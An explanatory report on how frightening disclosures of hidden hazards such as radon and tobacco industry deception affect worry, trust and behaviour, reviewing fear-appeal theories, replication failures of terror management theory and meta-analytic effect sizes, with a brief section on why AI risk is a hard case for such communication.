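# Fear-based disclosure of hidden hazards and public attitudes to AI risk

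## What counts as a frightening disclosure of a hidden hazard?

A frightening disclosure tells people about a danger they had no way of noticing, and describes the harm plainly enough to alarm them. Health departments, campaigners, courts, former employees and sometimes the responsible firms make such disclosures, usually in the hope that alarm will lead to action. People have long disagreed about whether it does. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) points out that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention considers frightening messages persuasive, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American prevention group, considers them counterproductive. Some of that disagreement, though probably not all, comes from people using the same words for different things.

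Radon is a colourless, odourless radioactive gas that seeps from rock and soil into houses through cracks in the foundation. It causes more than 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, according to *Comparing Communication Methods to Increase Radon Knowledge and Home Testing*, a randomised trial in a high-radon city. One American home in 15 has radon above the Environmental Protection Agency's recommended limit, yet 82% of the country's housing units have never had a radon test.

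Cigarettes are a different case because the public could see the hazard but not what the manufacturers knew and did about it. Smokers can see and smell the smoke, and surgeons published evidence linking it to lung cancer as early as 1939. In 1954 the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies set up a research committee to sow doubt about the science and calm smokers, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Internal documents later showed that the industry had known its products were carcinogenic and addictive, as *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* summarises. In 2006 a federal judge ordered the companies to publish statements correcting their deceptions.

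A hidden hazard is a danger that people cannot perceive, like radon, or one that those responsible concealed, like the harm cigarette makers knew smoking caused. News about the cigarette makers' files can change what the public thinks of the industry as well as of smoking, because the companies lied about the harm. News of radon in a house gives people nobody to be angry with. A hazard can also be of both kinds, as when a landlord finds a high radon reading and keeps it from the tenants.

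### Fear appeals, threat, efficacy, denial and reassurance

Disclosure covers any act that makes a hidden hazard public. "Fear appeal" is a narrower term for a message that tries to persuade people by describing the harm that will follow if they ignore its advice. A dentist who says "floss, or you will lose these teeth" is making a fear appeal. Many disclosures give no advice. A leaked memo about poison in a river, for example, will frighten people downstream without telling them what to do. Most of the experimental research concerns fear appeals, so applying its results to disclosures without advice requires some caution.

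The word "fear" in "fear-based disclosure" describes the message more than the audience's reaction. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 separate samples of people from experiments on fear appeals, but the experimenters had measured whether anyone felt afraid in only 71 of them. In the rest, they presented alarming material and inferred that it caused fear.

Threat combines how severe a harm seems with how likely it seems to strike oneself. A driver may believe that a crash at motorway speed would kill him but that he is unlikely to have one. He perceives high severity but low susceptibility, and so little threat. Messages can target either part separately. In a 1984 experiment that Tannenbaum and colleagues use as an illustration, one version of a text told women that one in fourteen women would develop breast cancer. Another gave the same figure and added that the reader ran that risk too.

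Efficacy also has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that a protective action works, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. A smoker who is sure that quitting would save his lungs, but also sure that he will never quit, has response efficacy without self-efficacy. Some messages try to supply both. One text on HIV told readers that condoms greatly reduce the risk of infection and are easy to use.

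Denial means reducing the fear without reducing the hazard. Smokers do this when they change the channel during a lung cancer advertisement, or dismiss the doctor in it as a killjoy. *Appeal to fear in health care* credits the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach with an early list of such reactions, from 1953, which includes avoiding thoughts about the topic, becoming hostile to the communicator, and forgetting the message or playing down the danger.

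Reassurance is the conclusion that a hazard is under control or does not affect oneself. Someone who hears a smoke alarm, sees burnt toast and goes back to breakfast is reassured, and usually right. Reassurance can also be wrong, and it is hard to tell from denial because both appear in a survey as a low score for worry. In research on radon, for example, younger people worried more about the gas and older people played it down. *The efficacy of public health information for encouraging radon gas awareness* treats both responses as appropriate, since exposure that begins late in life, especially after 65, carries a lower relative risk of lung cancer. It would therefore be a mistake to classify every older person who was calm about radon as in denial. To distinguish reassurance from denial, researchers have to ask what people understood as well as how they felt.

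### What a disclosure can change

A claim that a warning "worked" is incomplete until it names an outcome. Seven outcomes matter for hidden hazards.

| Outcome | What it means | How a researcher might measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Having heard of the hazard | Ask whether people have heard of radon |
| Perceived risk | How likely and how bad the harm seems | Ask people to rate the chance that radon will harm their household |
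| Worry | The feeling itself | Ask how often the thought of radon troubled them last week |
| Trust in the industry | Belief that the firms behind the hazard are honest and careful | Ask whether cigarette makers tell the truth about their products |
| Policy support | Wanting government to act | Ask whether the law should make house sellers test for radon |
| Salience | How high the issue ranks among the problems people consider important | Ask for the most important problem facing the country |
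| Behaviour | What people do | Count the test kits that reach the laboratory |

Awareness of a hazard, belief that it is harmful and action to address it often don't change together. *Using the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS) for Exposure Tracking* (Laflamme and VanDerslice, 2004) compiles answers about radon from telephone surveys in Washington State in the 1990s. The share of people who had heard of the gas rose from 72% in 1990 to 77% in 1993, but the share of households that had tested for it stayed between 7% and 9% from 1990 to 1997. In 1990, 81% believed that radon harms health. That belief then became less common, and the share answering "don't know" rose from 15% to 27% by 1997.

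Efficacy may explain part of the flat line. Fewer than a third of the Washington respondents said they knew how to test for radon. *Assessment of Community Awareness and Practices Concerning Indoor Air Pollutants* reports a similar pattern in a 2017 survey of Madison County, Alabama. About 70% of households there knew of radon, and most of those agreed that long exposure could be harmful. Only 17% knew that the health department would give them a free test kit, and of the 131 respondents who were aware of radon, 7.3% said their homes had been tested. These figures don't prove that ignorance of the kit held people back, since many may have known enough to test but not cared enough to do it.

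Even health care providers can also know about a hazard without it being salient to them. *Perceived risk of exposure to indoor residential radon* reports that most of the providers who answered a questionnaire in Tehran had heard of radon and could identify it as a radioactive gas. When asked to rank seven environmental hazards, they put air pollution first and radon last, below food poisoning.

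Researchers have tended to measure the outcomes that are easiest to measure. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* is a systematic review of 54 articles, only one of which recorded whether people got vaccinated. The others measured outcomes such as attitudes and intentions. Findings from such a literature that fear appeals "are effective" are therefore mostly about what people say after seeing one.

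### Experiments, before-and-after studies and polls

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign participants at random to see the frightening message or not. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference. This design gives the best evidence of cause, but only for that message, those participants and the moment of measurement, which may come minutes after they finish reading.

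What counts as a frightening disclosure also depends on what the comparison group saw. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the most frightening version in each experiment with the least frightening condition available, which could be no message, a neutral one or a milder warning. If the hazard is hidden and the comparison group read nothing, the difference between the groups mixes the effect of being afraid with the effect of finding out about the hazard. Isolating the effect of fear requires a comparison group that receives the same facts in a calm tone.

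Researchers can't randomly assign exposure to a real disclosure, so they often use a before-and-after study, which measures people on either side of the event. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* records that the corrective statements the 2006 ruling required of the tobacco companies first appeared on prime-time television and in major newspapers in November 2017. Suppose a team had interviewed smokers that October and again in January, and had found more of them trying to quit. The advertisements might have caused the increase, but so might New Year's resolutions or a rise in cigarette prices. The study would show that quit attempts rose and roughly when, but not why. Adding a comparison group that lived through the same months but never saw the advertisements would make the causal claim much stronger, though still weaker than randomisation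 would.

In a repeated poll, such as the Washington surveys, researchers ask a new sample of people the same question at intervals. These polls describe a whole population under ordinary conditions over years, which hardly any experiment does. They cannot follow individuals, so the overall figure might stay flat even as some people start to worry and others stop. Small changes can also be noise, since a simple random sample of about 2,100 people, the size of the 1990 Washington survey, has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points either way. The five-point rise in awareness is too large to dismiss as noise, but its cause is unclear. The state ran a radon awareness programme until 1994, and Washingtonians could also have heard about radon from television or a neighbour.

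### How to read an effect size

Experiments use different measures, such as worry on a seven-point scale or the number of clinic visits. To compare results, researchers divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. The result is the effect size *d*. Across their 248 samples, Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average *d* of 0.29 in favour of the more frightening message.

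On a worry scale from 0 to 100, if people who saw no warning average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, a *d* of 0.29 puts the warned group's average at 55.8 (0.29 × 20 = 5.8). If we pick one person at random from each group, the warned person scores higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation √2, or about 1.41, times that of a single score, so the average difference equals 0.29 / 1.41, or about 0.205, of these larger standard deviations. On a normal curve, that puts the difference above zero in about 58% of pairs.

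That is a real shift, but the two groups still overlap almost entirely. *It's the Effect Size, Stupid* (Coe, 2002), a guide for non-statisticians, gives the same 58% for a *d* of 0.3 and adds that someone who saw only a person's score could guess the right group 56% of the time. An effect of 0.29 is not unusual for psychology. *Putting scientific results in perspective* (Kim, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) cites 0.25 as the median effect in one sample of the field's studies.

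In their own experiments, nearly 5,000 participants imagined a contest in which they could rent a better boulder to slide across the ice. It travelled 104 metres on average, against 100 for the opponent's. Participants who learned only the averages could greatly overrate their chances of winning. Adding a confidence interval, the usual scientific remedy, sometimes made the error worse. Telling participants how often the better boulder would win made their estimates more accurate, which is a good reason to convert *d* to a percentage.

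The conversion assumes that scores follow a normal curve, and Coe cautions that it is very sensitive to departures from one. It also needs care when applied to yes-or-no actions. If 8% of households would test for radon unprompted, and a message raised everyone's inclination to test by 0.29 standard deviations, the same arithmetic implies that about 13% would test. Five extra homes in a hundred may be an excellent result for a cheap leaflet. But the published 0.29 does not justify that forecast, because it combines attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and most of the samples behind it measured only one of the three.

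### Why AI is a hard case

Artificial intelligence (AI) combines both kinds of hidden hazard and adds difficulties that neither radon nor cigarettes posed. Part of the harm lies in the future, especially the harm from existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. There can be no death toll to publish for that risk, and the AI incidents of 2026 bear on it only indirectly. Citizens cannot inspect an AI model the way householders can test for radon, so outsiders struggle to judge whether reassurance is justified. The firms that build the systems hold most of the evidence. Cigarette makers did too, and used that position to deny the danger. AI firms issue many of the warnings themselves, and the same statement can strike one listener as candour and another as advertising. Perceived risk and trust in the industry might therefore rise together or move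 in opposite directions.

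## Why might fear lead one person to act and another to deny?

Research on this question goes back to *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications* (Janis and Feshbach, 1953), an experiment with 200 high-school students in Connecticut. The students were divided into a control group and three groups that each heard a 15-minute illustrated talk on dental hygiene. The same speaker gave all three talks, with the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice on preventing it. The strong version emphasized pain, disease and damage to the body, the moderate version described those dangers more factually, and the minimal version rarely mentioned them. The students answered questionnaires a week before the talk, immediately after it and a week later.

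Students learned the facts equally well from all three talks. Those who heard the strong version rated it more interesting and better made than the other groups rated theirs, but they also disliked it more and complained more about its content. A week later, the minimal group reported following the advice most, while the strong group's dental habits had not changed significantly. The minimal group was also least swayed by a later message that contradicted the talk.

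Janis and Feshbach thought this happened because the strong talk made the students tense and the advice at the end did not fully relieve the tension, which gave them a motive to ignore the threat or play it down. Every group received the same facts, so the difference in behaviour probably came from the tone and the slides. There is weaker evidence that unrelieved tension was the reason, because the students may have ignored the strong talk for simpler reasons, such as finding it overdone. The experiment also relied on teenagers' reports of their own toothbrushing.

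Other experimenters soon got the opposite result. *Psychic defenses against high fear appeals* reports that the psychologist Howard Leventhal and his colleagues persuaded more Yale seniors to take free tetanus shots with a highly frightening message than with a moderately frightening one. In *Fear Arousal, Efficacy, and Imminency*, Chu (1966) gave talks about roundworm to 1,204 schoolchildren and counted how many then wanted to take a drug against it. The number rose with the size of the threat, its likelihood and the effectiveness of the drug. But as in Janis and Feshbach's study, the children who heard mild talks were better at resisting a later contrary message.

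Boster and Mongeau's review, *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, cites some experiments in which more fear produced more compliance and others in which it produced less. The results may have differed partly because the tasks did, since getting a tetanus shot takes a minute and brushing well takes daily effort for life.

### Fear as a drive

The drive model, which Janis developed with Carl Hovland and Harold Kelley, treats fear like hunger, as an unpleasant state that people try to end. Someone frightened by a message tries different ways to feel better, and whichever brings relief becomes a habit. A person who finds relief in going over the message's advice adopts it, but one who doesn't may get into the habit of thinking about something else.

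Janis later drew the relation between fear and persuasion as an inverted U. With very little fear, people have no reason to do anything. As fear rises, they pay more attention and comply more. Beyond a certain point, they put their effort into avoiding the subject.

The curve's main weakness is that it can fit both the dental and the tetanus results. The dental talks would have to lie on the falling side of the peak and the tetanus messages on the rising side, but we can't use the model to locate the peak before the results are in. The model also treats fear as necessary for action, although most drivers fasten their seat belts without feeling afraid.

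### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

In 1970 Leventhal distinguished between controlling a danger and controlling the fear it causes, which the drive model had joined. Someone who learns of a hazard can try to work out what to do about it, or try to manage the feeling. A man who smells gas might open the windows and call the gas company, which controls the danger, or control his fear by telling himself the smell is probably the neighbour's cooking. People can also do both, as when a patient books a scan but refuses to think about the result during the week before it.

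On this account, fear does not cause the protective action, so more fear does not necessarily mean more or less protection. But Leventhal's split describes the two responses better than it predicts them, since it does not explain why one person opens the windows and another blames the neighbour.

Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, first published in 1975, concentrates on the danger and breaks the decision into beliefs that an experimenter can vary one at a time. The original three were how severe the harm is, how likely it is to happen to oneself, and whether the recommended action works. The National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020) explains that they are multiplied because a person should have no motive to act if any of them is zero. Suppose a householder rates each on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives radon 0.9 for severity, 0.8 for likelihood and 0.5 for the chance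 that a repair would work. The product is 0.36, but it falls to zero if she decides that no repair works, however high the other two ratings are.

Self-efficacy came in later. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, had 153 undergraduate smokers read invented essays that varied how likely and how serious the health consequences of smoking were, how much quitting would help, and how able the reader was to control his smoking. The revised theory sorts such beliefs into two appraisals:

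- In the threat appraisal, people weigh severity and likelihood against the rewards of carrying on as they are, such as the pleasure of a cigarette.
- In the coping appraisal, they weigh response efficacy and self-efficacy against the costs of the protective action, such as weeks of bad temper.

People protect themselves when both appraisals are high. Rogers also switched from multiplying the beliefs within each appraisal to adding them. The theory gives several reasons why a frightened smoker might not quit, but it explains less about how he deals with his fear while he keeps smoking.

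### The extended parallel process model

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, combined the two responses Leventhal described with the beliefs Rogers identified in the extended parallel process model. In this model, described in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995), people who receive a warning first appraise the threat. If it seems trivial or irrelevant to them, they do nothing. If it seems serious and likely, they become frightened and then appraise efficacy. People who believe they can avert the harm try to control the danger, while people who believe they can't avert it try to control their fear. The greater the threat seems, the stronger either response is.

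Witte's critical point is where perceived threat overtakes perceived efficacy. People with high efficacy never reach it, so a more alarming message only makes them more willing to act. People with very low efficacy reach it at once. Those in the middle accept the advice more readily as the threat grows, until it looks too big to handle and they give up. Their response follows Janis's inverted U, but Witte predicts that it peaks at the critical point, so raising efficacy should move the peak.

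When a message contains nothing about efficacy, as with a disclosure that gives no advice, Witte expects people to fall back on past experience and prior beliefs. The same leaked memo about a poisoned river could therefore lead one reader to buy a water filter and another to stop reading the news.

Witte also uses the model to criticise official reassurance. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, European authorities tried to lower the perceived threat by telling people that their own countries' reactors were safe. Many people wanted information about efficacy instead. In a poll she quotes from near two French nuclear sites, 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if an accident happened, while 11% wanted information on the risk of one.

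She uses radon as an example of a warning that failed at the first step. She argues that tests were cheap and simple, but that people never considered testing because they thought their own homes had lower levels than average and underestimated how serious the gas was. Those who did suspect a serious problem at home were more inclined to test. This fits the model, although it was an expert who described the test as cheap and simple, and the model depends on what householders believe.

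### Scoring two householders

Witte used a simple calculation to compare efficacy with threat. In her illustration, a person answers four questions about threat and four about efficacy, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Subtracting the threat total from the efficacy total gives a score between −24 and +24. A positive score predicts that the person will control the danger, and a negative score predicts that they will control their fear.

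Two hypothetical householders have just read that radon is common in their town. One owns her house and has a neighbour whose radon level fell after he installed a fan. The other rents and doubts that his landlord would pay for anything.

| Statement, rated from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree) | Owner | Tenant |
|---|---|---|
| My home could have a high radon level | 5 | 5 |
| I could become ill from it | 4 | 4 |
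| Radon does serious damage | 6 | 6 |
| Lung cancer is a terrible way to die | 6 | 6 |
| **Threat total** | **21** | **21** |
| A fan brings radon levels down | 7 | 4 |
| Lower levels would protect my health | 6 | 3 |
| I could get my home tested | 6 | 2 |
| I could get a fan installed | 5 | 2 |
| **Efficacy total** | **24** | **11** |
| **Score (efficacy minus threat)** | **+3** | **−10** |

According to the model, the owner will order a test and the tenant will find a reason not to think about radon. They are equally alarmed, so a more frightening leaflet would not help the tenant, and by Witte's reasoning it would make things worse. She advises leaving threat out of messages to people like him and focusing on what they can do. Here, that might mean providing a free test kit and the housing inspector's phone number.

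The score is crude because it assumes that a point of threat counts the same as a point of efficacy, though nobody has any reason to think people's ratings line up that way. It also only makes sense for people who have already passed the first appraisal. A householder with a threat total of 6 and an efficacy total of 24 scores +18, far above the owner, yet the model predicts that he will do nothing because he never felt threatened.

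When Witte tested the rule, she first standardised the two totals by converting each to the number of standard deviations above or below the sample's average. This puts threat and efficacy on a common scale, but a score of zero now means that a person's two totals are equally far above or below average. Suppose the average threat total in the owner's town is 15 and the average efficacy total is 20, each with a standard deviation of 4. Her threat is then 1.5 standard deviations above average and her efficacy only 1.0 above, so her score becomes −0.5. The rule now predicts denial, although her beliefs haven't changed. Standardised scores average zero in any sample, so a good share of people will nearly always have negative scores, even in a town where everyone is calm and well informed.

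Witte's own tests were two small studies of students who read a message about AIDS and condoms. The first had 40 participants and the second 146, of whom 115 came back six weeks later. Nearly everyone rated AIDS as extremely serious, so she measured severity by asking the students to rank it among seven ways to die, including drowning and burial in sand. The scores were almost evenly split between positive and negative, 20 to 19 in the first study and 78 to 67 in the second.

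Students with positive scores had significantly better attitudes to condoms in both studies. They did not differ significantly from the other students in their intentions to use condoms or, in the second study, in their reported use, though the analysis of use included only about 59 people. The evidence on denial was less consistent. Students with negative scores were more inclined to avoid thinking about AIDS, but the difference was significant only in the first study. In the second study, students with positive scores more often called the message exaggerated or boring. This was the reverse of the prediction, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Witte described the results as preliminary and suggested that people who already protect themselves may dismiss a message they don't need.

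Much more research has followed. *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (2021), which applies the model to social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic, describes the findings on danger control as fairly consistent. Two student samples could not have settled whether threat and efficacy combine as Witte proposed, and pooled results from many experiments are a better guide. Her model remains useful because it distinguishes a person who isn't worried from one who is too worried to look, and the two need different messages.

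### Forms of denial, and how reactance differs

The tenant could control his fear in any of the ways Janis and Feshbach listed, by avoiding the leaflet, belittling the risk or attacking the health department that sent it. He could also come to believe that nothing he does will make a difference. This fatalism would let him accept everything in the leaflet and still do nothing.

Defensive avoidance, belittling and fatalism are hard to measure. Witte points out that people may not know they are avoiding a subject defensively, which limits the use of asking them, so she checked her questions against a memory test and a task in which students listed their thoughts. Some warnings are exaggerated, and a reader who belittles one because they noticed this is not in denial. Fatalism poses a problem for the theory itself because it is nearly the same as low response efficacy. A study that finds the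 two together may have measured one belief twice rather than shown that one causes the other.

Reactance is anger at being pushed to do something. Jack Brehm, the psychologist who introduced the idea in 1966, argued that people who feel they are losing a freedom want to get it back, sometimes by doing what they were told not to do. A teenager who lights a cigarette in defiance of a poster ordering him not to smoke may have no doubt that smoking causes lung cancer. This is a boomerang effect, a change opposite to the one the message was meant to produce. It doesn't require fear, and an order to use a particular bicycle rack can provoke it.

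Witte counts reactance among the fear-control responses, and measured it by asking students whether they felt manipulated. But an experiment should be able to separate reactance from denial. Keeping the threat the same but replacing "you must" with "you may want to" should reduce reactance and leave denial roughly unchanged. Adding a list of steps to take should reduce denial, but could increase reactance if it reads like orders.

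The classification matters most when the anger has a target other than the messenger. Witte includes angry protest among the fear-control responses of people living beside a nuclear reactor. Protest may well relieve fear, but it may also get the reactor closed, which would control the danger more thoroughly than anything one resident could do at home. Her model covers individuals and the actions open to them, and leaves out collective efficacy, the belief that people acting together can remove a hazard.

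### Terror management theory

In the models so far, death is just the most severe outcome, but terror management theory, which dates from 1986, gives it a special role. As Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) summarise the theory in *Registered Replication Report*, people know they will die, the knowledge distresses them, and they ease the distress by holding to cultural values that give life a purpose beyond survival. Reminding people of their death should therefore make them defend those values more strongly. Researchers call the reminder "mortality salience" and the reaction "worldview defence".

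Unlike the efficacy models, this predicts that a warning that brings death to mind may make people hold more firmly to their group's values, even values unrelated to the hazard. A man who takes pride in being a fearless driver might respond to a film about fatal crashes by driving faster. Telling him how easily he could slow down would not address that pride.

Hundreds of published experiments appeared to support the theory, and the average effect in a pooled estimate from 2010 was *d* = 0.82. With an effect that large, a randomly chosen person who had thought about death would outscore a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 72% of the time.

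The best-known attempt to repeat one of the classic experiments found almost no effect. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019) recruited 21 laboratories and 2,220 participants to repeat a 1994 study in which Americans who reflected on their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. About half the laboratories followed a procedure developed with advice from the original researchers, and the rest designed their own from the published description. Neither group reproduced the effect. The effect size in the final analysis was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17), on a measure nearly identical to *d*. With an effect of that size, a person reminded of death would show a stronger preference than a person not reminded about 52% of the time.

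Defenders of the theory objected to the timing of the data collection and to the analysis. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election as US president, and Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff acknowledge in *Many Labs 4* that at least one of the original authors would not have run a study of American patriotism at such a time. Armand Chatard and two colleagues argued that the preregistered plan called for at least 40 participants in each condition, and they found a significant effect when they dropped the laboratories that fell short.

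Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues responded in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science* by running the analysis under all 45 combinations of the rules for excluding participants that either side had used or that they themselves thought defensible. They used Bayesian methods, which can distinguish evidence of no effect from a failure to find one. Most combinations gave evidence against the effect. This largely resolves the objection about sample sizes, but no reanalysis can resolve the one about the election.

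Rife and colleagues tested an earlier step, whether writing about death brings death to mind. In 22 laboratories across 11 countries, 3,447 students wrote about either their own death or dental pain, and some then completed word fragments such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced an average of 0.17 more death-related words, out of a possible six. The effect was small, and the experiment did not test whether people went on to defend their values.

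The timing of the effect also counted against the theory. Its proponents had held that people push thoughts of death away at first and that the thoughts return later, so many of their experiments include a delay. Rife and colleagues found more death-related words without a delay than with one. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, a commentary on the result, treats this as a serious contradiction, because the supposed rebound was the reason for measuring worldview defence after a delay. However, the laboratories collected their data in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when students in both groups may already have been thinking about death.

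Smaller replications have also failed, including two experiments with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans reported in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough review of the literature, found more mixed evidence. It examined between 643 and 825 studies using several methods to correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results, but the methods gave conflicting answers. The review concluded that some studies probably reflect real effects, that many individual findings may be spurious, and that future researchers should plan for a correlation of 0.18, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.37.

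Most of the original experiments were far too small to reliably detect an effect of that size. The average study had around 28 people in each group, so it would find a statistically significant result only a little more than a quarter of the time if the true *d* were 0.37. Yet nearly all of the hundreds of small studies report success, which suggests that many failures went unpublished. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a hostile commentary on the review, argues that the literature contains no credible evidence for the theory. Its calculation cannot rule out that every significant result was a false positive, but it does not establish that they all were.

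The failed replications tested worldview defence after a brief writing exercise. A warning that one's own house may cause cancer is a much stronger reminder of death, but nobody can assume that the theory would hold up better in that case, and its advocates built their case mainly on the writing exercises. Anyone who uses the theory to predict how people will respond to a warning of human extinction is relying on an effect that 21 laboratories could not find.

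## Do frightening health messages change behaviour?

In experiments, frightening messages change behaviour by a modest amount on average. The main evidence comes from Tannenbaum and colleagues, who screened 430 reports and kept 127, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The average effect was 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), which is unlikely to be due to chance.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages changed behaviour as well as attitudes and intentions. They calculated each effect separately in addition to the average, which could have been positive even if behaviour hadn't changed.

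| Outcome | Samples | Average *d* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 110 | 0.23 | 0.11 to 0.34 |
| Intentions | 163 | 0.31 | 0.24 to 0.38 |
| Behaviour | 70 | 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.42 |

Frightening messages changed behaviour about as much as intentions, which is a little surprising, since most people intend to do more than they do. The comparison is imperfect because the three rows come from partly different experiments, and researchers may tend to measure behaviour when the action is easy. Some of the behaviour was also self-reported. In an experiment on bulimia, for example, participants said whether the message had led them to seek help.

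The participants' average age was just under 23, and 145 of the 248 samples consisted of university students. Researchers usually measured the outcome on the day people saw the message (194 of the 244 samples with a recorded delay). The evidence is therefore strongest for what students say and do within hours of a warning.

Publication bias doesn't seem to explain the result, though it may explain results in the literature on terror management theory. The 22 samples from dissertations, theses and conference papers had an average effect of 0.32, compared with 0.28 for journal articles. But the interval for those 22 samples runs from 0.00 to 0.63, so the check is weak.

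### Which messages had larger effects?

Tannenbaum and colleagues then sorted the experiments by what the message contained and what it asked people to do.

| Feature of the message | Samples | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Included a statement about efficacy | 92 | 0.43 |
| No statement about efficacy | 154 | 0.21 |
| Recommended a one-time action | 82 | 0.43 |
| Recommended a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 |
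| Stressed both severity and susceptibility | 78 | 0.39 |
| Stressed susceptibility only | 20 | 0.43 |
| Stressed severity only | 125 | 0.23 |
| Stressed neither | 17 | 0.12 |

The first two contrasts fit the theories well. Messages had about twice the effect when they told people that the recommended action works or that they could carry it out. They also had about twice the effect when the action was taken once, like a single vaccination, rather than repeated, like daily exercise. The same difference may separate the early tetanus and toothbrushing experiments.

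The severity of a harm and the reader's own risk seem to matter for different outcomes. Messages that stressed only severity improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was uncertain (interval −0.08 to 0.42). Messages that stressed only the reader's risk improved intentions and behaviour, though the interval for behaviour starts at 0.01. Messages that stressed both had the clearest effect on behaviour (interval 0.24 to 0.63). A campaign to get householders to test for radon should probably not rely only on describing lung cancer.

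Effects were also larger in samples with more women. Each additional ten percentage points of women went with an increase of about 0.03 in *d*, so the expected effect in an all-female sample is about 0.15 larger than in an evenly mixed one. Researchers often recruit women to test messages about particular subjects, such as breast cancer or calcium intake, and the subject could account for the difference. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that women respond more strongly than men to the same warning. For behaviour alone, the increase was similar but not statistically significant.

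That objection applies to every row of the table. Experimenters randomly assigned people to messages, but they did not randomly choose which experiments would include efficacy statements or recommend one-time actions. Experiments with efficacy statements, for example, may have differed from the rest in other ways too. These contrasts are good reasons to design a message one way or another, but they are weaker evidence of causation than the overall effect.

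The same data allow a test of Janis's inverted U, which predicts that a very frightening message will do worse than a moderately frightening one. The test requires at least three levels of fear, which only 21 samples had. In these, the strongest messages did about as well as the moderate ones (*d* = −0.05, interval −0.34 to 0.24). For behaviour alone, the interval runs from −0.63 to 0.56, which is too wide to rule out either a decline or a benefit from adding more fear.

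### Did any of them backfire?

Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that there were "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire, meaning that no category of message, action or audience had an average effect significantly below zero. The closest to an exception was a set of 18 samples in which the message mentioned death and discouraged something that supports people's self-esteem, such as tanning. Terror management theory predicts that fear appeals will backfire in these cases, and the average effect was negative, at −0.11. But the interval runs from −0.41 to 0.18, so the result could easily be noise.

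This is a claim about averages, and the individual results varied a great deal. About 85% of the variation between samples was more than chance differences in who took part would produce. We can use that figure to estimate how widely the true effects are spread:

1. The confidence interval is 0.13 wide, which makes the standard error of the average about 0.033 (0.13 / 3.92).
2. Multiplying by the square root of 248 gives a typical spread of about 0.52 for a single sample's result.
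3. If 85% of the variance is real, the standard deviation of the true effects is about 0.48 (the square root of 0.85 × 0.52²).

If the true effects are normally distributed with an average of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.48, about a quarter of them are below zero. This estimate is rough because it treats the samples as equally informative, and a few unusual results could inflate the spread. Still, the average effect can be reliably positive even if a fair number of frightening messages do worse than milder ones would have.

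It's hard to say in advance which messages those are. The text mentioned earlier, which told readers that condoms greatly reduce the risk of HIV and are easy to use, stressed severity, susceptibility and efficacy, which is everything the theories recommend. Its effect was −0.32 among the 122 young people in that experiment, some of whom were in juvenile detention. With so few participants, chance could explain a result of that size, but it doesn't support the theories' advice.

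### Why six experiments gave a different answer

Peters, Ruiter and Kok reached a much less favourable conclusion in their 2013 meta-analysis, *Threatening communication*. They included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied threat and efficacy independently, so that every combination occurred. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

To see why they insisted on this design, suppose a clinic sends out four versions of a letter about cancer screening, each to 100 people, and counts how many book an appointment.

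| | Mild letter | Frightening letter |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy low | 20 | 16 |
| Efficacy high | 24 | 36 |

The frightening letter leads to 12 extra bookings when efficacy is high and 4 fewer when it is low. A researcher who averaged these effects would report a gain of 4 and conclude that fear works a little. One who sent only the high-efficacy letters would report a gain of 12. Neither would discover that the frightening letter reduces bookings when efficacy is low. A researcher with all four groups can calculate the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects of fear (12 − (−4) = 16).

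Most experiments on fear appeals don't have all four groups. Tannenbaum and colleagues included them anyway, which gave them far more data, but they had to compare experiments that used efficacy statements with different experiments that didn't. Peters and colleagues compared people within the same experiment, but they had only six experiments and could say little about how the result might vary with the topic or the audience.

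The rules also changed the meaning of "low efficacy", which in Tannenbaum's analysis meant that the message contained no efficacy statement. But readers of such a message may already know they can do what it recommends. A student who reads an alarming leaflet about tetanus, for example, doesn't need to be told that he can walk to the campus clinic. The positive effect of 0.21 for messages without efficacy statements therefore doesn't prove that fear works on people who feel helpless, who are the people Peters, Ruiter and Kok worry about.

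Peters and colleagues blame flawed methods for most of the inconsistency in the literature. They advise using threat only after pilot studies have shown that the whole intervention raises efficacy. The following year, in a paper led by Ruiter, the group reviewed six meta-analyses and concluded that information about coping promotes protective action more than information about the threat does, and that self-efficacy matters most. They recommended looking for alternatives to fear.

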